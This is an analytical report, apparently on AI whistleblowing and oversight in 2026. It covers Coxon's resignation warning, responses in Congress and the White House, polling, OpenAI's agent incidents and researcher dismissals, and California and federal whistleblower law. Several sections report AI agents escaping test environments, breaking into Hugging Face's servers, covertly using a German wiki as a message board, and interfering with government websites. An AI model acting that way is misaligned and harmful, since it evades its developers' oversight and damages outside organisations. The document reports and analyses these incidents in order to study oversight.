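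Three weeks later, in late September, the company's IPO prospectus leaked. It gave investors a similar warning, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Lawyers try to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence of executives' private beliefs than Hubinger's post. But it makes the belief harder to dismiss as the view of a few worried researchers.

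### How far the posts spread

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News. By the evening of 9 September, Mills put the first post at over 115 million views. One user can view a post several times, so the true audience was probably smaller, but it was still larger than any the 2024 right-to-warn letter reached.

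Gizmodo's staff were "gobsmacked" that such familiar news had spread so widely, and attributed it largely to lucky timing. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Hubinger's confirmation instead. Hubinger's reply surely helped, because it made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. But the timing was also unusually good. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had escaped from test environments, and Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given their own warnings days before.

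### Calls for action in Congress

Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI the day after Coxon's posts. By 11 September, dozens of members had asked for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They had several different remedies in mind:

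- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems, so that a person could shut them down. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced it with him.
- Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested the same to the House Democratic leaders.

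The first two questions in the test of effect are easy to answer for the calls themselves. They followed Coxon's posts within days, and BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them as a response to his concerns. Reuters also found that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that it included lawmakers who don't often argue forcefully about AI.

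There are other serious explanations for the reaction, though. The agent incidents had already prompted calls for tighter rules. On 9 September OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, after some of its agents had gone rogue. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing down by even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). His essay came too late to explain the first calls in Congress, and it may have been partly a reply to his staff. The incidents and OpenAI's warnings gave members of Congress good reasons to worry, but the incidents had been public for weeks before so many members spoke out together. Coxon therefore deserves much of the credit for the timing and breadth of the reaction, but considerably less for the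 underlying concern.

Coxon deserves even less credit for any legislation. When Solender wrote, Sanders and Casar had only promised their bill. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Johnson and the other Republican leaders had shown no sign of treating the warnings as urgent, so the kill switch bill had almost no chance of passing before the election.

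The select committee had better prospects, but only in the following Congress. Solender's unnamed sources said the idea had wide support and a decent chance, though some members disliked it because existing committees would lose jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, hadn't decided whether to pursue it if his party won the majority. Other Democrats also talked about AI as a task for 2027. A committee can hold hearings and demand documents, which might be more useful than a hurried bill, but creating one wouldn't require frontier developers to do anything.

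### The sceptics

Some members of Congress were unmoved. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained of alarmism. A senior Democrat on an unnamed congressional committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Solender let this lawmaker stay anonymous "to offer candid thoughts", though AP's rules forbid anonymous opinion. As a result, readers can't tell whether the lawmaker sits on a committee relevant to AI.

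The same lawmaker still supported a select committee because it would be a waste for their own staff to learn extensively about AI when the panel could do the work for them. Support for a new committee is evidently not a reliable sign that a lawmaker is alarmed about AI.

Moran took a position between the two camps. He wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI", but also that "we need AI to flourish", and he called for prudent policymaking. He supported legislation himself, as the Republican behind the kill switch bill.

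The sceptics' best argument is that Coxon gave Congress nothing to examine. Josh Hawley could ask Meta for a specific document in 2025 because Reuters had described it. In September 2026, members of Congress had only a belief, three names and one rough probability. Their proposals ranged from a shutdown button to a complete ban, partly because a general warning of extinction doesn't imply any one remedy.

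### The bill from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

The News International made the boldest claim about Coxon's influence, writing that his resignation achieved what a decade of hearings and failed bills had not, by uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. They were Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to the paper, the bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the release of models that create catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz's involvement was striking because he had tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost by 99 votes to 1.

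The claim fails the first question in the test. In late July, Thune told Reuters he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", BNN Bloomberg reported. That was more than a month before Coxon resigned, and possibly before he had decided to. Thune's remark doesn't establish when each senator joined, so it is just possible that one of the three signed on in September. No report says so, and it would be odd for senators that far apart to settle a regulatory bill in a few days because of a post on X.

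The posts may have drawn public attention to the bill. Cruz discussed it that week on *The View*, a daytime television programme with a far wider audience than a committee hearing. But reporters had already asked Thune about it in July. The bill wasn't yet public when Cruz spoke, and Thune hadn't said when it would be.

The sponsors of Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act cited OpenAI's exit agreements, which contradicts the claim, also in The News International, that Congress had ignored every earlier insider. The disclosure of those agreements reached far fewer people than Coxon's, but it gave senators a specific contract term to prohibit.

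### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu.

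The accord is morally binding, which means nobody can enforce it in court. Google's weapons pledge had the same status, and the company eventually deleted it. The accord has one advantage over that pledge because six companies signed it together, and any that backs out will do so in front of five competitors. It also vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but told reporters that it was just "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

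Opponents in Congress blocked a safety-review bill that day, so the accord gained no legal force. It was therefore the main federal response to that month's alarm, and it left the companies to supervise themselves.

There is little reason to credit Coxon with the accord. It came three weeks after his posts, but Basu presents it as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures and doesn't mention him. Those failures, the companies' own appeals for rules and Amodei's call for a slowdown explain the accord at least as well as his posts do. It was also close to the opposite, in spirit, of what he had asked for. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, while Trump wanted them to press ahead because he feared that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Even if Coxon's posts helped bring about the accord, he would probably consider it inadequate.

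### The New York City Council hearing

New York's city council gave Coxon a more direct role. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and she invited him to a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times reported that morning that he had agreed to appear alongside executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). It said Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo were also expected to testify.

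Meta committed early to attending, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after Menin's office warned that they could face subpoenas. The council issued one to SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded. Mark Zuckerberg had turned down Hawley's invitation to the US Senate a year earlier, so a city council's success in bringing in four of the largest developers is notable, even though they sent policy and research staff instead of chief executives.

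On the day of the hearing, the council was still considering several bills. One, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties the city recovers from AI companies after reported violations. Others would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in some circumstances, and would require outside validation of some systems before anyone could deploy them in the city. A city's powers over AI are limited because most regulation belongs to the state and federal governments.

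Coxon's resignation explains why he was on the witness list, but it is much harder to connect with the bills. Menin's reward scheme would not have helped him, since he reported no violation and there would have been no penalty to share. His argument that private companies shouldn't make these decisions alone fits the validation bill better, but the agent incidents fit it too, and they gave the council actual failures to cite.

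### Public opinion

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly that autumn. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarised the results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll by AP and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also covered adults nationwide.

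| Poll | Published | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds: at least "moderate"; 22%: very small or none |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | The speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

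These figures describe a worried public, but support for a pause depended heavily on how the question was worded. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing development. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and only 30% chose to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. People who want some restraint on AI will often accept a pause if a poll offers nothing milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Sanders's proposal therefore had less support than Politico's 48% suggests. Independent safety standards had much more, with 86% in Quinnipiac's poll in favour of requiring them even if that slowed development.

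Politico also found that only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, a suspicion Coxon had tried to head off. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Americans seem to believe the industry's warnings about its products while distrusting nearly everything else about it, which may be why a resignation persuaded people more easily than an executive's speech.

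The public was less divided by party than Congress. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Even so, Republican leaders who took no action weren't simply following their voters.

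A single poll can't show whether Coxon changed public opinion, although the "now" in Landymore's headline implies a change. Quinnipiac had asked one of its questions before, on 30 March 2026, more than five months before the resignation. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac describes as "little changed" from March. So the summer's incidents, Altman's warnings, Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay together barely changed the answer.

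That question is an imperfect measure, because people asked about daily life may think of jobs or scams, and their fear for human survival could have grown without changing their answers. But the result resembles the inflation finding in the television experiments of 1982. Americans were already pessimistic about AI by March 2026, which left less room for another warning to change their minds.

The poll questions also measure opinion more than salience. They record what people think about AI when asked, but not whether they would rank it above the cost of living when choosing a candidate. The best evidence that salience rose comes from Congress, where Reuters found that members who had rarely spoken up about AI were now doing so. But that attention was very recent, and most of the House was about to go home for six weeks to campaign.

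## Unreported AI incidents and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers, July–November 2026

Jacob Coxon warned members of Congress but gave them nothing specific to examine, while reporters and outside researchers were uncovering specific incidents that same month. OpenAI's *agents*, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had interfered with other organisations' websites, and the company had apparently kept quiet about at least one case for weeks. Around 1 October it also dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its contact for an outside investigation.

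### Who disclosed the incidents, and when

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The breach went unnoticed for more than a week, according to a later Reuters story carried in Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July that Hugging Face had already disrupted the intrusion and begun to investigate by the time OpenAI contacted it.

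Hugging Face also went public before OpenAI disclosed its part, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support AI whistleblowers and are hardly neutral about OpenAI, but anyone can check the order of the announcements.

OpenAI then discussed the breach at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August and in a blog post on 26 August. It also allowed assessments by two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. When members of Congress asked for more information, the company pointed to all of these, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

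A second incident had started earlier, but none of that material disclosed it. In May, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for agents behaving this way. They counted more than 15,000 edits and took their findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September.

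Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it to themselves while they dealt with Hugging Face. Von Arx and Byrd had seen repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees after the episode, which suggests that somebody at the company knew about the wiki but does not show when its executives found out.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company couldn't respond to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it. This was a fair answer to questions about the findings, but OpenAI didn't need the report to say when it had first heard of the wiki. The spokesperson also said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. That explains its omission from the breach report, but not why OpenAI hadn't disclosed it separately. Within days the company admitted that its incident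 reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

On 23 September, The New York Times reported another incident involving OpenAI's agents, this time at a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Two days later it reported others involving the websites of US government agencies. Around 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of those cases was a second in which the company's agents had targeted the Australian government.

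| Incident | When OpenAI knew | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | After Hugging Face had begun to respond | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, in July | Less than a month |
| German wiki, from May | "Weeks" before publication, according to two unnamed sources | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Weeks after OpenAI knew, and more than three months after it began |
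| Australian Medicare website | No date given | The New York Times, 23 September | Unclear |
| US government agencies' websites | No date given | The New York Times, 25 September | Unclear |
| Activity affecting over 100 organisations | No date given | OpenAI, around 1 October | Unclear |

Koch and Nolan don't say when OpenAI itself discovered the later cases, so their accounts can't show how long it waited or whether it was getting faster. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew about the wiki for "months", but Reuters, citing people who described what officials knew, reports weeks. Nolan's figure may count from May, when the activity began.

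Press coverage probably helped prompt the 100 alerts. They came within four weeks of the wiki story, which had already led to OpenAI's admission about its reporting, and within days of the two Times articles. But Congress had been asking questions since July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the hacks. A company that searches its records after one serious breach is also likely to find others, even without press coverage. Sam Altman explained the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

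### Warnings inside the company

According to the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to Altman at the end of October, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

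The lawmakers were citing the newspaper, so their letter isn't a second source. It does add that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from them didn't mention the warnings. That earlier letter, from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, had specifically asked about a report that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system, which it didn't monitor by default. A full answer could naturally have mentioned that employees had raised the subject.

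The account is plausible because OpenAI has admitted something similar before. In 2024 a company representative conceded that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week. If the Times is right about the 2026 warnings, the employees used internal channels to reach people with the authority to act, who heard them and decided that speed mattered more.

Reuters reported a similar conflict after the breach. Four people told it that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was "false" that its legal team had discouraged investigation, but its denial didn't cover the other colleagues.

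### The dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes the allegation to people who spoke to the Journal. The Journal's first version of the story did not name the researchers. The newspaper later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, again citing anonymous sources, according to *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a digest of the first day's coverage.

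OpenAI's statement to the Journal was more general. The company said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and had acted outside its procedures. In the passages that reporters quoted, OpenAI did not accuse anyone of giving secrets to an outsider, so the most serious version of the charge came from the unnamed sources.

The researchers said nothing in public for a week. On 8 October they posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership and safety oversight groups. OpenAI answered on X the next morning, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It still didn't describe what any of the researchers had done, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers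 over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies.

Each of the researchers gave a different account of the events behind the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and said that talking to METR was his job.
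- Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep the reasoning of AI models understandable to people. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

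If these accounts are right, OpenAI gave a single explanation for at least two kinds of conduct. "Accessing" could refer to Wang's email, and "handling" to Korbak's and Balesni's conversations. OpenAI may also have evidence that none of the three has mentioned. Employers often have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, particularly if the details would reveal the secret they were trying to protect, but OpenAI could still have said which rule each person broke.

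### The Signal messages

According to a more detailed account that appeared in late October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. Bloomberg had reported at the start of October that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is different from model design, although a reporter could easily confuse the two.

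The disappearing-message setting shows that someone wanted the messages deleted, but not what they contained. Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email in 2023 to send his memos about Altman to his fellow directors. People who discuss security for a living may use the setting for everything. The missing messages could have supported either OpenAI or the researchers, so their absence creates the same difficulty for both.

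Greenblatt worked for Redwood, one of the two organisations that OpenAI had invited to study the Hugging Face incident. Redwood's staff therefore had a legitimate reason to talk to OpenAI's, which makes the contact look less suspicious. The invitation still wouldn't entitle them to everything an employee chose to share.

Free Press Journal also writes, wrongly, that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, October 2026) dates the arrest to 9 October, more than a week after the dismissals, so it can't have prompted them. The arrest does show, however, that OpenAI's worries about insiders had some basis.

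Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated and dismissed the three, and Korbak and Balesni describe their own contact with outside safety groups. The claim that someone passed on confidential information remains an allegation. The researchers deny it and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". The story about phones and Signal doesn't appear in either of OpenAI's early statements and is best treated as unconfirmed.

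### Leakers, whistleblowers or neither

Casar called the three researchers apparent whistleblowers, but that fits neither side's account, because neither has described them warning METR or Redwood of a suspected danger. Korbak and Balesni say they talked to outsiders because their work required it, which would make what they shared an authorised disclosure. The Journal's sources say the researchers were leaking.

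Pozen's term *pleak*, for a disclosure that superiors tolerate but never approve, may fit best. A researcher assigned to help an outside investigator has to decide many times a day what to answer, and nobody can approve each reply in advance. Managers may be comfortable with this for months, then decide that it has gone too far. The researcher and the company could then sincerely disagree about whether he was doing his job or breaking the company's rules.

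Charlie Bullock, who works on AI policy at the research group LawAI, wrote that California law protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who disclose to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect the alleged disclosures, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan, who quotes him, agrees that the three researchers probably wouldn't qualify for protection. Bullock had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

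OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said the stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers. According to his account, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and HR had given him an official warning for it. He also said that, in interviews before his dismissal, the company asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

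This is Aschenbrenner's own account of his dismissal, but it is relevant because the memo went to the board, the most obvious place to take a concern without leaking it. He was also complaining that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, so he is unlikely to have been careless with them.

### The letters from House Democrats

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had promised a bill with Bernie Sanders to pause advanced AI, had been questioning OpenAI since the summer. On 10 August, he led 28 members of Congress in a letter complaining that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026)). He found OpenAI's answer inadequate and asked again, with a deadline of 15 September. He sent similar demands to Anthropic and told both companies that their unwillingness to provide information was "deeply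 concerning", according to his office.

Other members had the same trouble. In a post that Koch and his co-authors link to, Representative Pat Ryan accused OpenAI of "refusing to tell" members about other incidents.

In the third letter, dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

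The dismissals clearly prompted much of this letter. As soon as the news broke, Casar had promised to demand answers, and the lawmakers cited the dismissals as their reason for writing. But the inquiry predated the letter, and Casar would probably have kept asking about the agents anyway. The signatories belonged to the House minority, so they could request documents from OpenAI but couldn't compel it to provide them. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to their questions.

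Officials with stronger powers also acted. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI for a wider inquiry into the security risks of its models, and the FTC began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan. Both moves were public by 1 October, the day the Journal broke the story of the dismissals, so the dismissals can't explain them. The incidents are a possible explanation, which suggests that reporting on agents did more to bring in regulators than reporting on the three researchers.

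### The pause and outside access

According to the lawmakers' October letter, OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers asked it to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. The company had also briefly paused some training in August to add safety measures, before Reuters published the wiki story. The letter can't have caused the October pause, which it describes as already under way. The incidents themselves most likely caused both pauses.

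On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but monitors built after an incident can detect that incident more easily than the next one, because their designers know what to look for. An outside evaluator could test the monitors on cases their designers hadn't seen.

OpenAI's policy on such evaluators was unsettled. It had given METR and Redwood six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but critics thought this was too little time and access. On 12 September Altman said that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". At the end of that month OpenAI signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to outside evaluation. Anthropic had said in September that it would let outsiders such as METR verify its safety practices.

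The dismissals came two days after the accord. Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. The contradiction is less clear than they suggest, because a company can admit an evaluator and still insist that information go through agreed procedures. But the evaluator then depends on what the company chooses to show, and informal conversations with staff are one of the few ways to find out what is missing. In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

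### Do the dismissals discourage reporting?

The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissals had weakened a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni also said OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Some circumstantial evidence supports Balesni's view. The three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to the introduction to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). In early September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as harder to monitor, so the researchers' work was inconvenient for the company at the time. But they could still have broken rules, and no published document shows that anyone at OpenAI dismissed them because their work was inconvenient.

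OpenAI also has a substantial interest in secrecy. Details of a model's architecture or the systems it runs on can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, and staff at a well-meaning nonprofit may not have secure phones. An employee who sincerely wants to improve safety can still do damage by sending the wrong diagram to a friend, so OpenAI's rules would protect very little if employees could decide which outsiders to trust with its secrets.

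The dismissals can frighten OpenAI's staff even if they don't know whether the dismissals were fair. They know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs after dealing with sensitive information, and that the company hasn't said exactly what was prohibited. Employees will probably avoid permitted conversations as well as prohibited ones. The reported search of personal phones, if staff believe it happened, will make them even more cautious.

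Wang's account matters most for internal reporting. If she told the company about her own mistake within minutes and lost her job partly because of it, colleagues who make the same mistake have an obvious reason to keep quiet. That would harm OpenAI's security as well as its safety work, since the company relies on employees to report errors that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI may dispute her account or have had other reasons for dismissing her, but it hasn't given employees another explanation.

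Some evidence points the other way. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an Axios report published the day after news of the dismissals, described elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. These researchers can quickly find another job. A junior analyst or a contractor has much less protection, and probably sees many things that the famous researchers don't.

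It is too early to measure how the dismissals have affected employees' willingness to raise concerns, and it may never be easy, because an unsent warning leaves no record. Anonymous staff surveys, or the number of concerns reported to the company's hotline before and after October, would be better evidence than the predictions of the three researchers, who have a grievance. Judging by public information, the dismissals probably discourage informal contact with evaluators more than reports to managers. OpenAI could reduce both effects without revealing secrets by telling employees what kinds of information they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who promptly reports an accident.

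## Formal disclosure channels compared with the press

As of December 2026, an employee of a frontier AI developer who discovers a danger can report it to a manager, a company hotline, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. Her legal protection depends on whom she tells, her job, where she works and whether the danger involves a violation of the law.

### Dangers that break no law

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, but mostly for people who report illegal acts, as signatories of the right-to-warn letter complained in 2024. These laws suit fraud better than AI risks, because a company may break no law by releasing a model its own testers consider dangerous. A tester who reports the release to the government may then have no protection from dismissal.

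There is no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, but since 2022 New York's general labour law has also protected private-sector workers who report such a danger to public health or safety. Employees of the same AI company can therefore have different rights depending on whether they work in Manhattan or San Francisco.

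### What California protects

California partly closed the gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but the Act doesn't list journalists.

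A catastrophic risk has to meet two conditions. It must be a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
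- evading the control of its developer or user.

The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

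The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger outside her own job doesn't qualify. Contractors don't qualify either, although an earlier version of the bill protected them. An analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty covers only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

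In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported the complaint that these changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) was also critical, though she welcomed the secure internal channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

"Illusion" is too strong a word, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. That law still protects an employee outside the safety team who reports that her company has violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its published safety framework. She lacks protection only when the danger she reports is lawful, but the new clauses were supposed to cover that case.

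The best defence of the compromise is that Governor Newsom might have vetoed a broader bill. He had already vetoed SB 1047, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". But his main objection to SB 1047 did not concern contractors.

### One danger under two standards

Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect many more people. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays someone to work, not just frontier developers. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about foreign spies seems to fit the security category.

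An invented case shows how much the two standards differ. A frontier developer in San Francisco is about to supply a model to hospitals. A tester finds that when a chart gives a patient's weight in pounds, the model reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the correct dose of a blood thinner. She thinks this could kill 20 patients before anyone notices. Her manager decides to release the model on time and fix the error in an update six weeks later. She tells the Food and Drug Administration, and the company fires her.

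SB 53's danger clause probably doesn't protect the tester. Her job is to check medical accuracy, so she may not be a covered employee. Even if she is, 20 deaths are too few, and a court might treat overdoses at different hospitals as separate incidents. An estimate of 500 deaths in one incident wouldn't help either, because a dosing error isn't a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. Sayidali and colleagues compare the laws by the number of casualties, but the restriction to three kinds of event excludes at least as much as the casualty threshold does. They also leave out SB 53's protection for reports that a company has violated the Act. That protection wouldn't help the tester, because the Act's safety rules concern the same catastrophic risks.

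California's general law might still protect her if the product broke federal rules on medical devices, but that protection would depend on those rules rather than on the danger she reported.

The federal bill fits her case much better. She is an employee, and the FDA is a regulatory agency. The danger is specific because she can name the drug, the error and the hospitals, and it is substantial because patients could die. The company's best defence is that a planned update was an appropriate response, but she only has to prove that she reasonably believed six weeks was too long. She would probably win, and a nurse who reported the overdoses would have the same protection.

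Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the bill's words about an appropriate response. They argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, could take years of litigation to interpret, and lets an employer point to any response, even a cosmetic one. This is their most important criticism, because federal employees already have the simpler standard and three decades of court decisions have clarified it. The bill's reasonable-belief test makes the problem smaller than they suggest, but a lawyer advising the tester before she called the FDA still couldn't promise her she was safe.

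### Incident reports

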